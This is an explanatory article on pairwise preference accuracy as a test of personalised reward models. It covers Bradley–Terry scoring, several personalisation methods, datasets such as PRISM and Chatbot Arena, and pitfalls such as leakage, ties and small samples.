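# Pairwise preference accuracy as a test of whether a model has learned a user's preferences, and what it says about personalised text

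## How a model's knowledge of one user's preferences is tested

Pairwise preference accuracy measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two texts a particular person prefers. It comes from research on personalised language models, which are meant to suit each user's preferences, whereas ordinary training targets what people prefer in general. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, gets one answer of three sentences and another of a full page, and picks the short one. Researchers record this choice and nineteen others she makes between pairs of answers. They give the model ten of the choices as evidence of her preferences, then show it the other ten pairs and have it predict which answer she picked in each. If it gets seven right, its accuracy for her is 70%. Random guessing would give about 50%.

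Each record in such a test is a preference pair: one prompt (the user's request), two responses, and a record of which response a given user chose. The predictions usually come from a reward model, a model that gives a response a score meant to stand for how much people like it. The higher-scored response is the predicted choice. Pairwise accuracy is then the share of held-out preference pairs, the ones hidden from the model, on which it scores the chosen response higher. For a user u with n held-out pairs,

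accuracy(u) = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen, u) > r(x, rejected, u)) / n

where x is the prompt and r the score. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, give this definition and call it standard practice. The inequality is strict, so a model that gives both responses the same score earns no hit. Some reward models produce no score at all: they are language models that read both responses and name the better one. The order of the two responses can sway such a judge, which is why Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, shuffle it at random.

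### From scores to choices

A reward model learns its scores from recorded choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If the short answer about the sky scores 2.0 and the long one 1.0, the difference is 1, which gives the short answer a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives the higher-scoring answer 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

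Accuracy records which response scores higher but not by how much. A lead of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 52%, counts the same as a lead of 3. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on learning from few labelled choices, points out that a different constant could be added for every prompt and every user without changing any predicted probability. The accuracy would not change either. Even perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence that a response scoring 2.0 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1.0 on another.

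The formula so far doesn't include the user. A shared reward model is trained on everyone's choices without information about who made them, so it makes the same prediction for every user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that the best-fitting shared model amounts to a majority vote. For a pair in its training data, the probability it gives each choice equals the share of people who made that choice. If seven people in ten prefer the short answer, that answer scores about 0.85 higher than the other, because sigmoid(0.85) is 0.70. The model then predicts "short" for all ten people and is wrong about the same three, however much data it has on that pair. If the ten split evenly, the two scores are equal and the model predicts neither answer.

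A personalised reward model is one whose score also depends on who the user is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe this as the step from r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where y is the response. The Bradley–Terry formula keeps its shape:

P(a preferred to b by user u) = sigmoid(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u))

Now the short answer can lead for one user and trail for another.

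### Making the score depend on the user

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. Dong and colleagues found this to be a strong baseline on three datasets, each with more than 50,000 samples from eight users or fewer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual amount of data at only 5 to 15 pairs per user. Most methods therefore also use other people's choices.

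One approach is to train a single model for everybody and give it a user vector, a list of numbers that represents one person's taste. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed variational preference learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. In VPL, an encoder network reads a few of the user's past choices and infers a range of plausible vectors, and the reward model scores each response using a vector from that range. P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, can instead store a vector for every known user, made up of a part shared by all users and a personal offset. A new user gets only the shared part.

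PAL, LoRe and PReF build each user's score from components that all users share, so that only the mixing weights are personal. In PAL, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, the components are prototype "ideal points" in a space of responses. A user's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and in the basic version responses nearer to it rank higher. LoRe, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and PReF, by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a weighted sum of K shared reward functions:

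r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · f₁(x, y) + … + w_K(u) · f_K(x, y)

For example, one component might reward detail and another plainness, with a long answer scoring 3 and 1 on them and a short answer 1 and 2. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer has the higher weighted total, 2.6 against 1.2. For a user with weights 0.2 and 0.8, the short answer does, with 1.8 against 1.4. Real components have no names when training ends, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label theirs, which gave descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". Only the weights have to be found for a new user, so few questions are needed. PReF asks 10 to 20, each time choosing the pair of responses for which the user's preference is most uncertain.

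A method's accuracy can depend heavily on which weights it allows. LoRe allows no negative weights, so with a single component it cannot represent a user who dislikes what another user likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on artificial users with opposed tastes. With one component, LoRe scored 51%, no better than chance, while their own variant, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe matched the variant when given two components. Eldagla and colleagues also learned from LoRe's developers that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the accuracies in the original LoRe paper, and they could not reproduce figures as high. Comparisons of methods by their published scores therefore need caution.

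A model can also receive information about the user as plain text. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, has a language model guess why the user made each past choice and keeps the guesses that led to correct predictions. It uses these to write a persona, a short description of the person, and adds it to the judging model's prompt along with the most informative past choices. Group preference optimization (GPO) also gives a model past choices, but trains the model to predict from them. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a separate transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the preferences of many groups or individuals until it can read a handful of example choices and predict the rest. The transformer receives the examples as numerical summaries of the text and needs no further training for a new user.

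### Turning a score into text

A reward model only scores responses. The language model that writes them is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and there are several ways to use the scores to steer it.

Fine-tuning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Direct preference optimization skips the explicit reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and P-RLHF uses a personalised version of it. Rezk and colleagues judge that fine-tuning a separate policy for every user is computationally infeasible at scale. VPL and P-RLHF avoid this by training one policy that takes the user vector as an extra input.

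Best-of-N does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to the prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used this procedure to compare six of the methods above (PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe, GPO and SynthesizeMe), using each to pick from the same pools of 64 candidates. The drawback is that the policy must then write 64 responses for every one the user gets, and Rezk and colleagues consider the delay too long for personalised text.

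Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the response is still being written. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step this method takes the policy's most probable candidates and ranks them by

score(token) = log P(token | text so far) + λ · r(token | text so far, u)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Say the policy gives "perhaps" a probability of 0.6 and "clearly" 0.3, and the reward model, having learned that this user dislikes hedging, gives them 0.2 and 1.0. With λ = 1 the totals are −0.31 and −0.20, and "clearly" goes into the text. With λ = 0.5 they are −0.41 and −0.70, and "perhaps" stays. The same reward model can thus produce different text depending on a setting that its pairwise accuracy does not involve.

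In-context learning needs no reward model and no training. Researchers put examples of the user's past choices or writing into the prompt of the policy, the model that writes the responses. SynthesizeMe also puts past choices into a prompt, but that prompt goes to a model that judges responses. Researchers can still run the pairwise test on this policy. Rezk and colleagues check which of the two responses the policy gives the higher probability per token when the user's examples are in its prompt.

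### Why accuracy became the standard measure

The obvious alternative is to ask the user, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. They showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt, and used the first 15 choices to learn each volunteer's preferences. For the last 15 prompts, one answer came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the other was a version of it rewritten to suit the volunteer, who did not know about the rewriting. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is a win rate for new text, not a pairwise accuracy, which would measure how often the model correctly predicted the volunteers' choices. The result required 420 new human judgements for one method in one configuration, and the interval is still almost twenty points wide. Testing another method would require new judgements, because it would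 produce different answers.

Bose and colleagues say personalised text is difficult to evaluate with existing datasets because researchers can hold out some of a user's recorded choices but cannot ask the user to judge newly generated responses. Researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead. Bose and colleagues think such judges tend to favour the dominant taste, which is a problem when the test is meant to measure how well a response suits a particular user.

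Even without personalisation, fully testing a reward model means training a language model on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that the resulting language model is what ultimately matters, but that training one for every test is "prohibitively expensive". Measuring pairwise accuracy requires no such training. It also requires only people's choices, not the true reward behind them, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives as a main reason for its adoption. Once the pairs exist, researchers can run the same test on any number of models with very little extra work, and another laboratory can repeat it. Accuracy also tests the reward model separately from the process that turns its scores into text, so a weak result can be traced to the reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) still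 compares personalised reward models by pairwise accuracy, on three benchmarks.

The test is inexpensive and repeatable, but a high score does not by itself show that a model has learned a particular user's preferences. Much of what one person likes, most people like, so a model can choose correctly in many pairs without knowing anything about the user. On Ma and colleagues' test set, the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash received no information about the users and still picked the response written to fit the user's wishes in 75.94% of pairs about lifestyle and personal development. A higher score also may not predict text that the user will like better, because ranking two finished responses is a different task from writing a new one. Rezk and colleagues report methods that differed by 20 points in accuracy but produced text of almost identical quality.

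## Choosing the human judgements, and what each dataset can show

Researchers can compute accuracy for each user only if the dataset records who made each choice. Many preference datasets don't. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that typical datasets collapse several annotators' votes into one majority label, which discards the votes of those who disagreed. PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Reddit TL;DR do keep an anonymous ID for each person. These datasets differ in who made the choices, what the options were and how many choices each person made, so a high accuracy means something different on each.

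### PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Reddit TL;DR

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) through Prolific, a website for paid online research. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leans white, Western and educated. The researchers paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they want from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial.

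Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone and gave two answers at each turn, which the participant rated the same way. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The dataset has 68,371 rated answers from 8,011 conversations.

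Computing pairwise accuracy from ratings requires converting them into preference pairs. Suppose a participant rates four answers 85, 70, 64 and 30. These make six pairs, and the higher-rated answer in each counts as chosen. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, which removes the pair rated 70 and 64 and leaves five. All five come from one prompt and the same four answers, so they provide less information about the participant than five separate choices would.

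Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. It opened in May 2023 (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor cannot judge a model by its reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes, and the total had passed 3 million a year later.

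These totals include little data on any one visitor. Ryan and colleagues started from a public release of 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users, about two and a half each. Many votes also have no chosen response for a model to predict. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, of which 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad".

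Reddit TL;DR contains choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. OpenAI collected them from paid contractors, who followed its instructions on what makes a good summary. The dataset is especially useful because several people judged some of the same pairs, so researchers can see directly where they disagreed. Halpern and colleagues used a subset of 3,217 pairs with an average of 7.56 annotators each, and on average 84% of the annotators sided with the majority. The task is narrow, though, and a person's taste in summaries may not predict which answers they prefer about health or politics.

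### How many votes does a ranking for one person need?

Someone who has voted only twice on Arena provides one vote to learn from and one to test on. Researchers therefore keep only the most active users, but even these may not have voted enough. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used the same release of 33,000 conversations and kept the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, fewer than one in a hundred users. These 115 had written 59 different prompts on average. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the 20 models in the data by each user's votes alone and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

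They built each ranking in two ways. The first was Elo, a rating system from chess that starts all models at the same rating. After each vote, it raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result was unexpected. The second was to fit the Bradley–Terry model to the user's votes, with a strength for each language model in place of a score for each response. They compared each ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

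With Elo, the average correlation was 0.43. With Bradley–Terry it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails to represent most individuals and that many people have "fundamentally different model preferences".

The votes are too few to support so strong a conclusion. Twenty models form 190 possible match-ups, and a user with 25 votes has judged at most 25 of them. Each model then appears in two or three votes, or about six for a user with 59. If a user prefers one model's answers 60% of the time, that model still has about a 46% chance of winning half or fewer of its six votes. A user who agreed completely with the crowd would therefore often produce a ranking quite different from the crowd's by chance.

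Bradley–Terry is especially unreliable with so little data. If a model has won all of its few votes, its best-fitting strength has no upper limit, and it goes to the top however weak its opponents were. This could explain much of the gap between the two methods, which used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths individual preferences towards the overall ranking, so Bradley–Terry shows more of the true differences. But each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so nothing pulls them towards what other people prefer.

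The significance tests don't settle the matter either. Only 9.6% of users had a Bradley–Terry ranking that correlated significantly with the overall one. But with 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant, so a user could agree moderately with the overall ranking and still fall below that threshold. It would be better to compare the real users with simulated ones who all share the crowd's taste and cast equally few votes. If the simulated users' correlations were also near zero, the result would not be evidence about taste. PRISM gives some reason to expect this, because Kirk and colleagues found that even the pooled ratings of 100 randomly drawn participants gave a noisy ranking of the 21 models, with little difference among the top ten.

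Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, this cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction model's design by its error on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users. If the result holds, another problem is that differences in what people ask about would explain part of what looks like taste.

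### Other reasons for a choice

Comparing users' ratings without controlling for topic partly measures what they talk about. A programmer and a poet may want the same things from an answer and still prefer different models, because one model is better at code and another at verse. Kirk and colleagues point out that if men asked more about aliens, and GPT-4 were weak on that subject, the ratings would suggest that men dislike GPT-4. In PRISM, the model Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and low in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

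Separating taste from topic requires different people to judge the same answers to the same prompt. Arena visitors write their own prompts, and each prompt gets only one vote. Fradkin and colleagues therefore estimate how widely tastes vary among all voters but not what any particular voter likes. They add that some of the variation may come from the same person wanting different things at different times. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, though a few happened to ask the same thing. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who asked the same question, but the answers came from varying sets of up to four models, so these participants were not all choosing between the same texts.

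Sometimes one answer is simply better, and predicting the choice requires no knowledge of the user. Ryan and colleagues found Arena and PRISM pairs in which one model answered the question and the other wrote nonsense. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of every Arena answer from 0 to 10, and of everything they measured, accuracy affected votes most. With all else equal, an average voter picks an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases. The later turns in PRISM partly avoid this problem because both answers come from the same model, but such answers are more alike, and participants' ratings of them differ less.

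A choice also doesn't show the reason for it. The user who picked the short answer about the blue sky may like short answers, or she may have noticed a mistake in the long one. Ryan and colleagues distinguish content (what the answer says) from presentation (how it says it), and a vote alone doesn't show which of the two decided the choice. After each conversation, PRISM asked participants why they had preferred the model they rated highest, for example how much good writing had mattered. Their reasons only weakly matched what they had said they wanted in the survey.

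With enough votes, a statistical model can separate the two. Fradkin and colleagues fitted one to 115,396 Arena votes to estimate the effects of accuracy, length and formatting separately. A voter with average tastes prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. But 42% of voters prefer the answer without the table, 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. A personalised reward model could exploit such differences, but these estimates pool the votes of many thousands of people. No single user in the release that Ryan and colleagues and Gârbacea and colleagues used has cast nearly enough votes for the same analysis.

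PRISM is less suitable for studying presentation. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not distort the ratings or tire the participants. Knowing that someone likes a full page of explanation therefore does little to improve a model's accuracy on PRISM. Arena answers, by contrast, average 800 tokens, and many contain lists, headings and bold text. PRISM is better suited to studying differences over values and opinions, because most of its conversations were about personal or controversial subjects.

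Why people judge answers also matters. Kirk and colleagues warn that feedback tasks often rely on a technology company's narrow definition of a good answer. The contractors who labelled Reddit TL;DR were given such a definition, so their 84% agreement may reflect shared tastes, shared instructions or both. PRISM participants were given no definition, but they were paid, and Kirk and colleagues caution that their incentives may differ from those of the wider population. Arena voters are unpaid, but many come to test the models, and votes on trick questions mostly show which model answered correctly. Ryan and colleagues report that software errors and questions about AI are the most common subjects there.

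### How Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by applying three filters in turn to the Arena release and PRISM, to try to remove the pairs that have least to do with personal taste. The table gives the number of preference pairs left after each step, with the number of users in brackets. The starting figure for PRISM counts rated answers, from which they then formed pairs.

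| Step | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Prompts and answers open to personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five language models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Each user must have at least five pairs, so that there are some to learn from and some to test on. This rule removes more than nine in ten Arena users but few PRISM participants.

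The second filter used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. For example, it keeps a request to explain gravity to a five-year-old but removes a request to sort seven numbers. Ryan and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand to develop this filter. With well-chosen examples in its prompt, the model agreed with their labels 83% of the time, up from 77%. It still disagreed with them on about one example in six, so the filter probably kept some factual questions and removed some matters of taste.

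The third filter is meant to remove pairs in which one answer is plainly better. Ryan and colleagues had five language models predict the user's choice in each pair, once with the answers in each order, and removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that the user's choice in such a pair was either too obvious or, if it went against all five models, probably a mistake or a deliberately perverse vote.

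This filter lowers the accuracy of language-model judges whether or not the remaining pairs have anything to do with taste. Take one verdict from each judge, and let f be the share of the five judges who back the more popular answer. If the user picks that answer with probability q, the judges' average accuracy on the pair is

q · f + (1 − q) · (1 − f) = ½ + (2q − 1) · (f − ½)

When all five judges agree, f is 1 and their average accuracy equals q, which can be high. When they split three to two, f is 0.6. Even if users always sided with the three, the average would be only 60%, because the other two would be wrong every time. If users side with the three in 60% of such pairs, the average is 52%.

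Suppose there are 100 pairs. The judges all agree on 60 and correctly predict the user's choice in 45 of those. On the other 40 they split three to two and average 52% accuracy, which adds about 21 correct predictions. Their accuracy on all 100 pairs is therefore about 66%. Filtering out the 60 unanimous pairs lowers it to 52%, with the same judges and users.

Other language models that judge much like these five will also lose accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five, scored 57% on the Arena part and 54% on the PRISM part without information about the user. These scores don't prove that the users have unusual tastes, because the filter selected pairs that were hard to predict. A reward model based on the same Llama model and trained on Arena and PRISM choices still reached 71% on the Arena part without information about the user.

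Disagreement between language models is also only a stand-in for disagreement between people. The judges may split because two answers are almost equally good, and the user's choice may then have been nearly random. The 10% rule removes some of these near-ties from PRISM, but Arena votes do not record how strong the preference was. The filter can also remove real questions of taste. One user asked for films like the video game *Factorio*. Film lovers would surely disagree on this, but the filter removed the pair because all five models gave the same verdict.

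The resulting Arena test set is small, with 131 users and a median of 7 pairs each. PRISM has about 720 users with a median of 22 pairs each, but those pairs come from a median of only five conversations. Ryan and colleagues found that their method's accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional pair of a user's past choices they gave it. They did not find the same trend on PRISM, and suspect that extra pairs there mostly come from longer conversations about the same subject, so 22 pairs from a PRISM user do not necessarily reveal three times as much about that user's preferences as 7 pairs from an Arena user.

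### Simulated users

Researchers can get around the shortage of choices by simulating users. They write down what a user likes, have a program or a language model choose accordingly, and collect as many pairs as they need. They then know the right answer and can have every simulated user judge the same pair.

P-SOUPS defines its users by their positions on a few fixed dimensions, such as whether they like short or detailed answers, and a language model picks the answer that fits. UF-P-2 has two types of user and UF-P-4 has four, and each type judges answers by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. PersonalLLM gives each simulated user a different weighted mixture of existing reward models. The version Halpern and colleagues used has 263,256 pairs, far more than PRISM and the Arena release combined.

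Simulated users are easy to create, but a user defined by a fixed formula makes the same choice every time, whereas people sometimes change their minds. LoRe and PReF also score answers with a weighted mixture, the same form that PersonalLLM uses to define its users. This gives both methods an advantage on PersonalLLM that they may not have with people.

Simulated users can also differ from one another much more than people do. On UF-P-2, the shared reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* scored 49.9%, as expected if the two types of user were equally common and always chose opposite answers. The shared models also stayed near 50% on PersonalLLM, and reached 58% on UF-P-4. On sets like UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, almost any accuracy above 50% must come from information about the user, which makes the scores easy to interpret. Real users agree on a lot, so the same method's advantage over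 a shared model may be much smaller when people make the choices.

With only two types of user, a model also needs to learn only which type a new user is, and one informative pair may be enough for that. If the training data contain both types, the model has already been trained on many examples of the test user's taste, even though the user is new. High accuracy then shows that the model can sort users into known groups, but it is weak evidence that the model could learn a taste absent from the training data.

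Even with these clean data, a model may not learn preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* describes reward models that received a user's past pairs in their prompt. These examples raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 48% to 97% on the UF-P-2 training data, but it reached only 53% on held-out pairs. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that each user appeared to have the opposite taste. Averaged over their experiments, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Models could use the same shortcut in human data, because people tend to return to their favourite subjects.

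Simulated users can be inconsistent. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with tastes drawn from the distribution they had estimated from Arena votes, and added some randomness to each user's choices, so that the less suitable answer sometimes won. They then measured how quickly a system could learn a user's taste well enough to pick the best of ten models' answers. After 40 choices, the system had gained 58% of the benefit that full information about the user's taste would bring over using the prompt alone. The median Arena user in PersonalRewardBench has made 7 choices. The system also started with information about how tastes vary across the whole population, and its users' tastes never changed.

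## Computing the accuracy: splits, averages and margins of error

The same reward model can score 78% or 65% on the same group of users, depending on which of the users' choices researchers test it on. The score also depends on how they split the data, average over users and treat ties.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the users into training users and new users. The model learns from the training users how people's preferences vary.
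2. Divide each new user's preference pairs into a support set, which the model may learn from, and a query set, which stays hidden.
3. Adapt the model to each new user with the support set, for example by fitting the user's mixing weights or by putting the pairs into a prompt.
4. Score both responses in every query pair and count how often the chosen one scores higher.

For PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues used 40% of the users for training and 50% for testing. They used the other 10% to choose settings such as the learning rate, so that the test users didn't influence those choices. They sorted each user's conversations by time and used the first 70% of the pairs as the support set and the last 30% as the query set. A user with 20 pairs gives the model 14 to learn from and 6 to predict. The median Arena user has 7 pairs, which leaves only about two to predict.

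### Known users and new users

Researchers can also skip the first step and test a model on further choices by its own training users. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the term "intra-user generalisation" for success on this test, and "inter-user generalisation" for predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including people who contributed no training data. A chatbot needs inter-user generalisation whenever somebody new signs up. Barreto and colleagues point out that VPL was tested only on known users, although it can in principle adapt to new ones.

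How well a model predicts for new users depends on how many people the training data cover, as well as on how many choices they made. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a model's average error on the collected data and its average error over the whole population, with error measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

(g + √(g² + 18 · g · m · (W/n + B))) / 3m, with g = ln(2/δ)

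Here m is the number of users and n is the number of pairs from each. W is the variance in error among pairs from the same user, averaged over users, and B is the variance in average error across users. Using more pairs per user reduces W/n but doesn't change B.

With W = 0.2, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.6 percentage points for 20 pairs from each of 50 users. Unlimited pairs from the same 50 users would lower it only to 8.4, but two pairs from each of 500 users, also 1,000 choices in total, would lower it to 4.5. The bound holds for any fixed model, so it applies to test data too, and a thousand choices by a few people are weak evidence of how well a model will do for everyone else.

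A method may score lower for new users only because their choices are harder to predict. *PerSPL* reports accuracy for both known and new users, and on Chatbot Arena its method scored 83.0% for known users and 81.0% for new ones. But Skywork V2, a ready-made shared reward model that had learned nothing about either group, also dropped, from 80.3% to 76.9%, so the new users' choices were apparently harder to predict. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 labelled examples per known user, LoRe did better for new users (68.4%) than for known ones (65.3%). A fair comparison of the two groups therefore requires testing a shared model on both.

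### Averaging over pairs or over users

Suppose a model correctly predicts 16 of user A's 20 choices and 2 of user B's 5. Pooling all the choices gives 18 out of 25, or 72%. Averaging the two users' accuracies, 80% and 40%, gives 60%. The pooled figure estimates the model's accuracy on a randomly drawn choice, and the user average estimates its accuracy for a randomly drawn user.

The user average is a better measure of whether personalisation works for each user, because a high score on one very active user can't mask failures on everyone else. Active users also have larger support sets, so a pooled score gives the most weight to the people the model has the most information about. But the user average is noisier when some users have few pairs. If the model had correctly predicted one more of B's choices, the user average would have risen by ten points and the pooled accuracy by four.

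The table of Arena results in *PerSPL* mixes the two kinds of average. The scores for VPL and PAL pool all pairs, because the released code for those methods does so, while the other scores are averages over users. VPL's code also skips pairs that exceed its length limit, so its score covers 555 of the 571 test pairs. VPL and PAL trail the paper's own method by more than 15 points. The skipped pairs could account for at most about two points of VPL's deficit. It is hard to tell how much of the gaps is due to the methods themselves, because the averages differ and VPL and PAL run on much older language models (GPT-2 and OPT-350M).

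### Ties, near-ties and the order of the responses

The strict inequality counts a model's ties as errors, although random guessing would get half of them right. Exact ties are normally rare, but a technical fault can make them common. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study, which tested whether small classifiers could read people's preferences from a language model's internal activations. The software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two responses differed. This was the main reason the classifier received two identical texts in 649 of the 8,000 held-out pairs. Its accuracy was 56.5% with these ties counted as errors, 60.6% with each counted as half correct, and 61.5% with those pairs excluded. Counting each tie as half correct is fairer, and the number of ties belongs in the results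 because a large number is a sign of this kind of fault.

People can be undecided too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models on unfamiliar data, drops pairs with equal ratings before both training and testing. Ryan and colleagues also drop near-ties, using their 10% rule. Dropping such pairs usually raises the accuracy, because the remaining choices are clearer. If a model correctly predicts 70% of the choices in 60 clear pairs and 52% in 40 near-ties, it scores about 63% on all 100 pairs and 70% once the near-ties are removed.

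Scores on PRISM are not always comparable between papers. Rezk and colleagues obtained about 27,000 training pairs from it and Ryan and colleagues obtained 43,532, which suggests that they formed pairs by different rules.

Shuffling the order of the responses, as Ma and colleagues do, stops a preference for first place from inflating the score but still lets it cause errors. One of Kirin's classifiers scored 94.9% when the preferred response always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. In random order it would average 57.1%. Kirin instead scored every pair in both orders and counted a hit if

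s(chosen, rejected) > s(rejected, chosen)

where s(a, b) is the score in favour of the response shown first, a. A constant preference for first place adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. By this measure the classifier's accuracy was 64.7%.

A language-model judge that only names a winner has no scores to compare. Running it on each pair in both orders gives the same accuracy on average as picking one order at random, but it removes the random variation from that pick and shows how often the verdict changes with the order.

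### Leakage between the support set and the query set

A PRISM participant who rates answers A, B and C from best to worst produces three pairs. Suppose A–B and B–C go into the support set and A–C goes into the query set. A model that has fitted the two support pairs scores A above B and B above C, so it also scores A above C. It gets the query pair right even if it has learned nothing that would help on another prompt.

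This kind of leakage can inflate accuracy by many percentage points. In Kirin's first version, each pair appeared in the data twice, the second time with the two responses swapped, and a random split often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier's accuracy was 84.5%, and it fell to 61.5% after Kirin kept both copies in the same set and repaired the cut-off texts.

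Leakage can also lower a score. Another of Kirin's classifiers judged each response separately, and for 74% of the test responses, the other response in the pair was in the training data. The two responses shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the classifier tended to give the test response its partner's label, which was wrong. It scored 21.75%, far below chance, before the correction and 54.9% after it.

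A leaky split can raise accuracy on some examples and lower it on others, so the overall figure can hide both effects. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict what a speaker will do next in a dialogue, such as ask a question or confirm a booking. Two language models were given labelled earlier turns from the test dialogue. Their accuracy rose when the speaker did the same thing again and fell when the speaker did something new, while overall accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points. An unremarkable overall accuracy is therefore not evidence of a clean split. Of 78 dialogue studies reviewed in the paper, 22 did not clearly state what unit they had split by. Amini and colleagues advise assigning whole dialogues to one side of the split before cutting them into examples, and the same rule suits preference pairs.

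Ryan and colleagues ordered conversations by time to avoid leakage, but they don't specify whether the boundary between support and query pairs can fall inside a conversation. If it can, their shared reward model is affected as well. They trained it on everything except the test users' query pairs, so its training data would include earlier turns of the same conversation.

Splitting by user doesn't prevent leakage if several users judged the same pair. Rezk and colleagues found 1,809 distinct pairs in the version of PRISM used for PReF, each with choices by exactly 50 users simulated by GPT-4o-mini. If researchers split such data only by user, the test pairs also appear in the training data with other users' choices, and a model can memorise which response was more popular. Testing on new users and new text requires holding out both users and pairs.

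### Margins of error

A model that predicts 199 of 284 choices has an accuracy of 70%, but on another 284 choices it might score 66% or 74%. If the results on all N pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / N)

where p is the accuracy. For 70% of 284 pairs, this is 5.3 points either way.

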